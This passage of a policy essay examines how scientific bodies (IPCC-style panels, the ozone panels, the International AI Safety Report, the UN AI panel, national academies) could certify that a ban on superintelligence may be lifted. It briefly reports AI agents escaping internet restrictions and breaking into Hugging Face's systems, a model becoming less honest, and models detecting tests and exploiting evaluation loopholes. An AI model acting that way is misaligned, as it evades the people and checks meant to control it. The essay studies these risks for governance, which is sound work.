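Tests on one aircraft reveal a lot about others of the same type because they are nearly identical. But networks produced by the same training method can differ in size, data and behaviour, and even repeating a training run may produce a different network. Certifying a training method would therefore be more like approving a way of designing aircraft, and trusting every aircraft designed that way, than approving a single type of aircraft.

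Scaling up is the hardest of the three cases, because superintelligence comes from scaling up something weaker. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 treats the safety of each large step as a new question. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

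Requiring a new check when a model crosses a perplexity threshold would be much safer than issuing one certificate for all sizes, but it might miss changes that do not make a model more capable. Further training can change a model's conduct without making it much better at predicting text. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, and a threshold based only on perplexity might not have required a new check.

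A sound method can still fail through carelessness. In the month OpenAI cancelled that model, an agent from another of its projects got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A perfect alignment method would not have closed the gap. People who apply a method may also know too little about the product they have bought. Barrett and colleagues say that customers would benefit from safety cases for the general-purpose models they build on, but that frontier developers don't currently provide them.

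If the method were found to work, a regulator would still have to check whether each developer had followed it and whether each finished system behaved as the method predicted. Inspectors could check the first during training, but nobody could check the second until the system existed. A legislature could make an exception to the ban for supervised experiments, allowing one training run because the method was certified and forbidding any use of the resulting system until it was certified separately. But a superintelligence might escape or deceive its overseers during training, so the evidence for the method would have to be strong enough to justify that run without tests on the finished system.

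## What an IPCC-style assessment could and could not certify

Someone would have to collect evidence like this, weigh it and report how far experts agree. The obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988 to tell governments what scientists know about global warming. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own, and member governments approve a summary of their findings. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), the IPCC's assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades.

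### How governments and scientists share the work

Governments control the start and end of each report, and scientists control most of what happens in between. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) set out the stages:

1. Experts at a scoping meeting draft an outline. Governments decide whether to commission the report and agree its scope, timetable and budget.
2. Governments and accredited organisations nominate authors. An elected board of scientists chooses among them and can add others, aiming for a mix of views, regions, gender and experience.
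3. The authors write a first draft, mostly from peer-reviewed research, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment.
4. Governments and experts review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Two to four review editors, who may not have written the chapter, oversee the revisions.
5. Governments approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, usually over about a week.

Governments "accept" the long chapters behind the summary, which means that they consider each chapter comprehensive, objective and balanced but haven't debated it line by line. After that, authors can change the substance of a chapter only to make it consistent with the summary. If diplomats rewrite a sentence in the summary, the scientists can therefore end up changing their own text to match, though they have to list the changes.

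"Consensus" at the IPCC has at least two meanings. At the final session, it means no government still objects. If governments cannot agree, the rules require someone to explain the differing views and, on request, to record them. Among scientists, it can mean the conclusions that everyone accepts or a fair account of everything that qualified people think. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in Part IV of a book-length study of the IPCC, report that participants disagree about which of these they are producing.

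Neither meaning involves counting scientists. The familiar claim that 97% of climate scientists agree about human-caused warming comes from separate studies. IPCC authors are also chosen for their range of views, not as a representative sample, so a vote among them would be weak evidence of what the wider profession thinks. An IPCC for superintelligence could describe expert opinion well and still leave a legislature unable to tell whether agreement was "broad".

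### Words for certainty

IPCC authors use a fixed vocabulary to say how sure they are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales. One is for confidence and has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. To choose a level, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. No formula converts the two ratings into a level, and the level is not a probability.

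The likelihood scale does express probability. Authors generally use it only when they already have high or very high confidence.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome that authors call likely might be almost certain.

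The confidence scale would improve on the Statement's clause, which requires only that scientists agree. Nearly all specialists might trust a control method that nobody has tried on a system close to superintelligence. Their agreement might meet the clause's requirement, but IPCC authors would write "high agreement, limited evidence". A legislature could require robust evidence as well as agreement.

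Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest grading a conditional finding in two parts, which would help with the awkward phrase "will be done safely". Authors could say how likely a method is to work if developers follow it, and separately how likely developers are to follow it. Readers could then see whether the doubt was about the science or about how companies and states would behave.

The likelihood scale is too coarse for extinction, because its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers anything up to 1%. Authors can give a narrower numerical range if they know enough, but they probably wouldn't know enough about superintelligence. Under the guidance, authors should describe only the evidence and the agreement, without a confidence level, when scientists understand a process poorly. A candid panel might write "limited evidence, low agreement" about most ways of controlling a superintelligence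 today. That would be enough for a government to conclude that the consensus condition had not been met.

The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them. This precaution would matter more for superintelligence, because colleagues who wanted the ban lifted would have a reason to press doubters to agree.

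### The review of 2010

The IPCC tightened its rules after its 2007 report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In February 2010 the IPCC (2010) defended its process by pointing to four safeguards: balanced author teams, comprehensive use of the literature, two stages of review, and word-by-word approval by governments. It also asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to examine its procedures. The council published its review that August, and the IPCC made improvements as a result, according to Hicks and Ward's outline of how the panel writes its reports.

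The reviewers found that the IPCC's three working groups, which cover the physical climate, its impacts and how to limit warming, described uncertainty differently. In the summary on impacts, authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence. The reviewers recommended that all three groups rate evidence and agreement, which led to the scale above. They wanted to keep government approval but have delegates send more of their comments in writing beforehand.

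In 2011 the panel adopted a protocol for correcting errors and a conflict-of-interest policy. At a meeting in Kampala that November, the IPCC (2011) revised its rules on review transparency and approval sessions. It now publishes drafts, reviewers' comments and authors' replies after a report is finished. These rules are worth copying for AI because they let outsiders check whether authors answered an objection or ignored it.

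### A panel that cannot agree on its timetable

The IPCC's seventh round of assessments began in July 2023, and governments still have not decided when to publish its three main reports. In October 2026 in Addis Ababa, they failed to agree for the sixth time in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). When the session resumed online in December, they agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026). IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan* notes that governments had settled the timetables of the previous two rounds with little difficulty.

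Governments disagree about when the reports should be ready. Many European, African and Pacific countries want them in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, while a group led by Saudi Arabia, India and Russia prefers 2029. Kenya, with China's support, has asked for more time so that scientists from poorer countries can take part, which is a good reason but also a convenient one for oil exporters. A French diplomatic source quoted in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* said that the countries opposed to 2028 had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. They gave way when China sided with the majority.

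On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other organisations and treaties. American scientists can still contribute as individuals, but their government will no longer help to guide the assessments, according to an expert in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump withdraws U.S. from 66 international organizations and treaties* (2026). The IPCC still gave its membership as 195 states in March, and that count probably includes the United States, because the panel's rules define members as countries that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization. Losing its biggest funder has still hurt the panel. Scientists working on the new reports warned of a funding crunch in an open letter, which Berwyn (2026) described in November in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*.

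A similar dispute over superintelligence could decide the fate of a ban. If the ban stayed in force until a panel reported, a country behind in AI could prolong it by asking for more time to review the evidence. If the ban expired on a fixed date, as in Finke's proposed treaty, the leading country could ask for more time so that the ban ended before the panel reported. A treaty could prevent both by setting the assessment dates in its text, so that governments had no timetable to negotiate.

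Even without a dispute, the IPCC publishes full assessments only every five to seven years, while OpenAI found new problems in a successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after launching Astra. But under the IPCC's rules, the reviews could take as little as 14 weeks, plus a final round of government comments. A report on one narrow question could also be much quicker. The IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C of warming took less than three years from the governments' request to their approval. That would be fast enough to judge a control method that its developers had stopped changing, but too slow to judge each new model.

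### What counts as dangerous

The 1992 UN climate treaty commits governments to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Governments have therefore needed to know where danger begins, much as the Statement requires someone to know what "safely" means. The IPCC has not defined that threshold. Under its principles (IPCC, 2013), reports should be "neutral with respect to policy".

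In 2001 IPCC authors came as close as they could to setting a limit on warming with a diagram nicknamed "burning embers", whose colours show how different risks grow as the planet warms. Governments could use it to choose their own limit. De Pryck and Hulme describe a U.S. government reviewer who thought it came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought it too conservative about when the damage would start. When IPCC authors wanted a later version to mark 1.5 °C and 2 °C, the limits governments were debating, Britain proposed removing the lines so that the figure would look neutral. Governments eventually wrote those temperatures into the Paris Agreement themselves.

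If a law banned superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, an IPCC-style panel that kept to its rules would have to decline to say whether it was, because "safe" includes a judgement about acceptable risk. If politicians wrote a risk threshold into the law, the panel could assess whether superintelligence met it. That assessment could support a certification, but another body would still have to issue the certificate.

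### Bargaining over sentences

The line-by-line session gives each government a chance to weaken findings it dislikes. At the 2021 session on the physical science, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the sentence on human influence. Delegates kept the word but applied it to the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the whole climate system. The main finding survived, as main findings usually do, because changing the text without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism.

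Governments can get true statements cut from an IPCC summary more easily than they can get false ones added. In 2014 they fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both affected ongoing negotiations, and neither survived intact. Some frustrated authors suggested that the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. Authors have some leverage, though. When delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice that year, the authors threatened to resign and the governments found a compromise.

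In a report on superintelligence, cuts could be worse than changes of wording. Suppose the authors wrote that a control method had worked on every system tested, but that nobody knew whether it would work on much stronger ones. A government that wanted to proceed could accept the first statement and negotiate to have the second removed.

Government approval should appeal to supporters of the Statement, who want rival states to share a finding. Governments that have accepted every line of a summary find it harder to dispute the science later, in treaty talks or at home. But in 2018 the United States approved the summary on 1.5 °C of warming, then had the minutes record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. It later joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks.

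As a compromise, governments could choose the questions and comment publicly on drafts, while scientists kept control of the final wording. Governments would feel less bound by the result, but the people certifying a system would know that every caveat had come from a scientist.

### Least drama

Scientists may also weaken findings without government involvement. In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated changes such as sea-level rise more often than they had exaggerated them. They attributed this to professional values like restraint and scepticism, which make researchers reluctant to announce alarming results before the evidence is overwhelming. The panel can also err in the other direction, as the Himalayan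 mistake shows.

The IPCC's handling of the polar ice sheets is the best-known example. Its 2007 report projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by the 2090s, but left out possible changes in how quickly ice flows into the sea because its authors could not agree on how to estimate them. The next assessment included some of these changes, and its projections were higher. The climate scientist James Hansen called the original caution "scientific reticence". Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2007 that governments now needed a full account of uncertainty, including unlikely extremes, more than another consensus. Later IPCC guidance encourages authors to describe those extremes.

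It is hard to say which way scientists' dislike of dramatic claims would push a panel on superintelligence. They might play down the chance that a system would seize power, but they might equally hesitate to announce that people had learned to control something cleverer than themselves, which is at least as dramatic. The effect would probably depend on the question they were asked. Their caution would tend to keep the ban in place if they were required by law to confirm that a method was safe, but would help to end it if they were required to show that a project was dangerous.

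The IPCC bases most of its findings on direct measurements, such as those of temperature and sea level. Nobody has watched an ice sheet collapse in modern times, so scientists had to reason from theory and partial evidence, and the IPCC's consensus served governments worst on this question. Scientists would have the same difficulty with superintelligence, but for ice they at least have known physics and a geological record of earlier collapses.

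AI researchers also lack access to much of the existing evidence because companies hold it. The IPCC mostly reviews published papers and can use unpublished material only if reviewers can see it. A panel on superintelligence would need a legal right to inspect models and training records, which the IPCC has never needed.

### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer, is a closer model for a lifting condition. Its parties appoint three expert panels, which cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The treaty requires the parties to review its controls at least every four years based on the panels' reports. Governments do not approve these reports line by line.

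Parties can also act directly on the findings by adjusting the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party without new ratification. In 1992 the parties used this procedure to move the developed countries' phase-out of CFCs from 2000 to 1996.

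Adjustments have mostly made the treaty stricter. The better precedent for relaxing a ban is the system of exemptions:

1. A government asks for permission to keep producing or using a stated amount of a banned chemical for a stated purpose.
2. The technology panel and its specialist committees check the request against criteria that the parties agreed in advance. A use is "essential" only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible alternative exists.
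3. The panel publishes a recommendation.
4. The parties decide, usually for a year or two at a time, and the government has to apply again if it wants more.

This let asthma patients keep their CFC inhalers for nearly two decades while manufacturers developed replacements. The ban on making CFCs for other uses stayed in force.

A treaty on superintelligence could treat a supervised project similarly. A government would nominate one training run, experts would compare it with published criteria, and the parties would vote on that run alone. The general ban would continue, and a larger system would need a new application. The experts would have to judge only one builder. This process would also be less arbitrary than Scher and colleagues' provision for training above their limit, which depends on what the head of the treaty's technical body considers safe.

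The exemption system has also had problems. Developed countries were supposed to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, but several requested large exemptions for farming. The parties could not agree on the first requests in 2003 and had to call a special meeting the next year. American growers kept using the chemical on strawberries and other crops for more than a decade. The handful of companies trying to build superintelligence would exert much stronger pressure than the growers did.

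The ozone panels' procedure is more worth copying than their standard of proof. A mistaken exemption for methyl bromide meant a few thousand extra tonnes of a gas that breaks down within a couple of years, while a mistaken exemption for superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it. The panels could also check their advice against measurements of the atmosphere, and they mostly had to judge whether a substitute worked, which manufacturers could demonstrate.

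### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

In 2018, well before the Statement, Canada and France announced an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The United States resisted, fearing that the panel would slow American companies. It launched in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with the United States as a member, but it became a forum for joint projects and never produced assessments on the IPCC's scale.

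The idea returned in October 2023, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They wanted an independent group of experts to tell governments what AI systems can do and what is likely to come next. Neither this proposal nor the earlier one gave scientists a role in permitting or forbidding anything. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI, which also assesses but does not certify.

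The main criticisms of an IPCC-style assessment are that AI changes too quickly, that companies hold the evidence and that governments would politicise the results. In 2024, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, responded to such problems by suggesting that the UN lead a broad process in which all countries had a voice, while a smaller independent group wrote about the risks of advanced AI. The smaller group looks better suited to assessing whether the condition for lifting a ban has been met, but rival governments might trust it less.

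The IPCC's history is a good answer to another objection, that AI researchers disagree too much for a panel to have anything to report. In 1990 its scientists thought they were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. In 2021 they called human influence on the climate unequivocal. The panel was useful throughout those 31 years because it showed governments how far the evidence had come. But the planet was warming during that time, and each decade brought new measurements that could persuade doubters. While a ban on superintelligence held, a panel would have to track agreement about something nobody could observe.

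## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

Two groups of scientists already report to governments on advanced AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a British summit in 2023. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members took their seats in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. He also signed the Statement, so a government that wanted the ban lifted could complain that a supporter of the ban was leading the assessment.

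Both groups assess evidence, and neither certifies anything. A body that certified whether the Statement's condition had been met would need five things that an assessor can do without:

- A mandate to judge safety is legal authority to give a yes-or-no answer against a stated standard.
- Access to unreleased models means a right to test systems and inspect training records before anyone else can use them.
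- A rule for declaring agreement settles whose opinion counts, on what question, and how much agreement is enough.
- Speed matters because a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.
- Acceptance by the states that host the developers matters because only those states can easily inspect a company or stop it.

### The report that began at Bletchley Park

Governments at the AI Safety Summit, held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a shared account of the science. Britain commissioned it and appointed Bengio to lead the work. The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 and involved 75 experts, according to its abstract. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before an AI summit in Paris. Two short updates came out that autumn, one on what AI systems could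 do and one on safeguards. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), was published in February 2026 and had more than 100 contributors.

Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, as do the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The nominees give the chair technical feedback and, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel's membership, promote the findings at home. Bengio and the other independent experts have full discretion over the report's text, whereas governments negotiate the IPCC's summaries line by line.

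Companies and civil society groups comment on drafts, and the writers decide what to do with the comments. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page, for example, lists four Australian contributors from industry and civil society. The British government has more formal influence than any company because it commissions the work and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, as IISD notes.

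Under the UK government's published principles, the writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The 2026 edition's contributors range from Hinton and Russell, who signed the Statement, to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread as gradually as electricity did. The writers describe the disagreements but don't take a vote, so a government can learn what divides the contributors but not how many are on each side.

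### What the 2026 edition found

The International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. It reported that experts differ widely on how likely such an escape is. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems would act against people's wishes, and how much freedom companies will give them.

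The International AI Safety Report also cast doubt on testing. It said that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. It also said that good results in tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave afterwards. Millions of clean trials would be weak evidence about a superintelligence for much the same reason.

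The International AI Safety Report considers three courses plausible for AI progress through 2030. Progress could slow or stop if developers run short of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. The report also says that economists disagree about how large AI's effects on employment will be.

Experts' expectations for AI progress range from a plateau to rapid self-improvement, which makes the consensus condition harder to apply. Experts could draw different conclusions from the same evidence about a control method because they have different future systems in mind. A certifying body would have to specify the system before asking whether anyone could control it.

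### The UN panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI without a vote. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They are to synthesise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. They can also publish briefs on particular topics. Their remit excludes military AI.

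The UN recruited members through an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 for their expertise, with attention to geographical and gender balance, and the Assembly appointed them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. In March 2026 the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the UN cannot review or approve what the panel writes.

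The resolution requires every candidate to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and every member to keep the disclosure up to date. It doesn't say what should happen when a member has a conflict of interest, or require the UN to publish the disclosures. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that this is partly because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore have to devise the rules themselves.

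Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it was assessing. A tie to a company's funder is less direct than a salary from the company, but outsiders cannot judge how serious such a tie is without published declarations of interest.

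The two bodies also overlap. At least four members of the UN panel, including Bengio, contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, sat on the report's advisory panel. A legislature that consulted both bodies would therefore learn less from their agreement than from agreement between two independent groups.

### What the panel has found so far

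The UN scientific panel on AI published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) four months after electing its co-chairs. It warned that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, the panel wrote, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

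They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal, will follow instructions. They said that keeping such agents controllable as their abilities grow is an unsolved problem. If a parliament asked today whether scientists broadly agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", this finding would be enough to answer no. The panel's weaknesses would matter more if the answer were yes, because a mistaken yes would end the ban, while a mistaken no would prolong it.

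Supporters of a ban might still ask how firmly the members hold the finding. The members state that the text represents "a broad consensus" among them, though nobody has to endorse every point. They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. The first phrase is almost the same as the Statement's, and like the Statement, the panel doesn't say how broad a consensus has to be.

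Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, say this smooths over disagreement that the panel's mandate requires it to document. They also point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests but bases many of its own claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism comes from people who want the panel to succeed.

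The panel's first brief, in September, was about a security breach in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

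The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat their uncertainty as evidence that systems would stay controllable. This is close to the Statement's logic, in which uncertainty is a reason to keep the ban. The incident also shows how quickly an assessment can become outdated. Five months before the breach, the International AI Safety Report had described loss of control mainly as a question about future systems.

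### Washington and Beijing

The United States took part in the first edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second. The number of countries on the advisory panel fell from 30 to 29. China stayed, with Zeng Yi as its nominee. Governments do not formally endorse the report's contents, because their nominees only advise, so a place on the panel is the closest thing to official support.

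The split over the UN panel was sharper. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint its 40 members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. Euronews (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the appointment a "foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI". Two Americans still sit on the panel, because members don't represent their governments.

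China voted in favour, and two of the panel's members are Chinese. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, covered the first report respectfully, mostly by quoting the panel's press release. But the panel makes no rules, so supporting it requires little of Beijing, which has not had to accept a finding that would stop a Chinese company.

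### How far each body is from certifying anything

| Requirement | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to judge safety | None | None, and military AI is excluded |
| Access to unreleased models | None of its own | None of its own |
| Rule for declaring agreement | None; writers describe disagreements | "Broad consensus", undefined |
| Speed | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with a brief about two months after an incident |
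| Acceptance by host states | China takes part, the United States does not | China voted for it, the United States against |

The UN panel would be easier to adapt than the International AI Safety Report, because the General Assembly can revise the panel's mandate during a review in 2027. Governments would have to let the panel give verdicts, adopt a standard for it to apply, and drop the military exclusion, which would otherwise let a state exempt its superintelligence project by calling it a defence programme. The International AI Safety Report has no treaty or statute behind it, so the participating governments would have to write one.

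It might be better to keep the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel as assessors and create a separate certifier that had to consider their findings. The United States opposed the UN panel even though the panel can't set or enforce rules. If its members could also license a superintelligence, governments and companies would fight much harder over the 40 seats, and the panel might lose the independence that makes its assessments useful.

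Access would need to come from national law in the countries where developers work. The International AI Safety Report has an advantage because the institute that houses its secretariat tests some unreleased models, but it does so under voluntary agreements with the developers. The UN panel has no comparable arrangement. Its members live in dozens of countries and mostly meet online, so the panel would also need a permanent technical staff.

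A government can cut off access to a model even when the company is willing to give it. In June 2026, according to Tucker and colleagues, the U.S. Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. A treaty would therefore have to guarantee inspectors' access even when a host government had restricted a model.

A rule for declaring consensus would have to apply to each question separately, because an even split on some findings is possible even when there is broad agreement on the report as a whole. Suppose the UN panel published 100 findings, and each of its 40 members agreed with 95 and rejected five. The 200 objections could all fall on the same ten findings, with 20 members rejecting each, and one of those findings could be about control of superintelligence.

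Tucker and colleagues recommend that the panel publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority views, and state how strong the evidence is for each position. The UN panel could do all of this without any government's permission. For the International AI Safety Report, somebody would also have to decide which contributors had a vote, since they include a chair, writers, senior advisers and government nominees.

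Both bodies report far more often than the IPCC. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the UN panel's working groups publish every six months, with special reports on urgent topics, but the General Assembly required only one report a year. The panel's briefs partly make up for the less frequent reporting, but they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as Oweke notes, and the panel released the first one unedited.

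A certifier could take its time approving a project, since the ban would still be in force while it deliberated. It would need to withdraw approval much faster if inspectors found a flaw during training. Two months would be far too long, so it would need staff who could order a halt within hours and leave the full review for later.

Acceptance by the host states is the hardest requirement to add. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. A certifier that only China accepted would have little influence over most of the capacity to build a superintelligence. Moving the same scientists to another institution might not help, since the United States has turned away from both existing ones.

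### Calls for a body with more power

In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked in a letter for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. They argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Bengio evidently thinks this job needs something other than the panel he co-chairs. Setting standards is closer to certification, but the letter was about containing existing kinds of AI and did not propose a test for superintelligence.

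Guterres made a broader appeal at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, asking governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He also asked countries to make their safety assessments comparable and to build the capacity to test AI systems themselves (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate.

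According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, President Emmanuel Macron of France wants countries to open their markets only to developers that agree with the Paris Call for AI Security, a set of principles that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. His proposal to the summit would put pressure on developers whose own governments stay out. Countries could require a safety certificate in the same way. A developer that wanted European customers would have a reason to admit inspectors even if Washington didn't require it. But a company could still train a superintelligence and use it only at home, and a government could do so without needing any customers.

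## National academies and expert commissions as judges

The US government has turned away from both international panels, but it still takes advice from American scientists. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to advise the government. With its sister academies for engineering and medicine, it forms the National Academies, a private body that reviews published research and runs no laboratories. Unlike the panels, it has a long-established procedure for getting a small group of experts to sign a joint answer to someone else's question.

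### From a question to a signed answer

The EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016), in which the US Environmental Protection Agency reprinted the academies' own guides, describes how a consensus study runs:

1. A sponsor, usually a federal agency, agrees a written statement of task with the academies' staff. A governing board has to approve it and sometimes turns down a study that it thinks badly framed.
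2. Staff collect nominations for a committee of roughly 10 to 20 unpaid experts. Sponsors can suggest names but don't choose. The academies publish the provisional list for public comment, and members disclose their financial ties and past public positions in confidence.
3. The committee hears evidence in public and deliberates in private.
4. Outside experts, whose names the committee doesn't know, review the draft. The committee must answer their comments but need not accept them, and a monitor checks the answers.
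5. Every member signs off the final text. The sponsor has no chance to suggest changes.

The academies normally exclude researchers with a financial interest, such as shares in an AI company, but not those with strong opinions. Someone who has argued for years that nobody can control a superintelligence may serve, and the staff would look for someone who disagrees to balance the committee.

Most committees end in agreement, though the guides tell members not to water down their findings to get there. A member who still disagrees can publish a dissent of up to 5,000 words as an appendix, but only on matters within the statement of task. If Congress asked only whether a control method works, a member who trusted the method but expected companies to ignore it could not dissent on that ground. The people who write the statement of task would therefore decide whether the committee is asked if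 superintelligence *can* be built safely or if it *will* be.

The National Academies might decline to judge whether there is a scientific consensus on safety. Under their *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, they refuse studies with too little evidence and avoid those that would require value judgements. They also avoid sponsors who look like advocates, which probably excludes the Future of Life Institute. Congress would have to set the risk threshold, as it would for an IPCC-style panel. If the academies declined for lack of evidence, the ban would continue without anyone having ruled on whether the condition had been met.

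### Other academies and joint statements

Britain's Royal Society works similarly. It appoints a working group, sends the group's draft to independent reviewers and asks its governing council to approve the result. No statute requires it to balance its working groups or open their meetings, as one does for its American counterpart.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body that answers to China's cabinet. It runs more than 100 research institutes, one of which, the Institute of Automation, has built large AI models. Zeng Yi, who works at that institute, signed the Statement, so the academy's scientists can evidently take independent positions in public. But the academy could end up judging a project that belonged to its own institutes or to the government that funds them.

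Academies also issue joint statements through the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies that absorbed the council which reviewed the IPCC. In 2003, more than 60 academies used the partnership's predecessor to call for a worldwide ban on cloning human beings. Such statements are a good way to show that scientists in rival countries agree. But they are short, and an academy can only sign or not sign, so readers learn little about how strong the evidence is or how many of an academy's members would have objected.

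*Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002), a report by an American panel, proposed terms for ending a cloning ban. It recommended reviewing the science within five years, and said Congress should reconsider the ban only if that review found cloning likely to be safe and effective and a broad national dialogue favoured reconsideration. The Statement's two conditions closely resemble these, although the panel asked for a scientific review rather than agreement across the profession. Congress never passed the ban, so nobody has tested the terms.

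### The verdict on engineered crops

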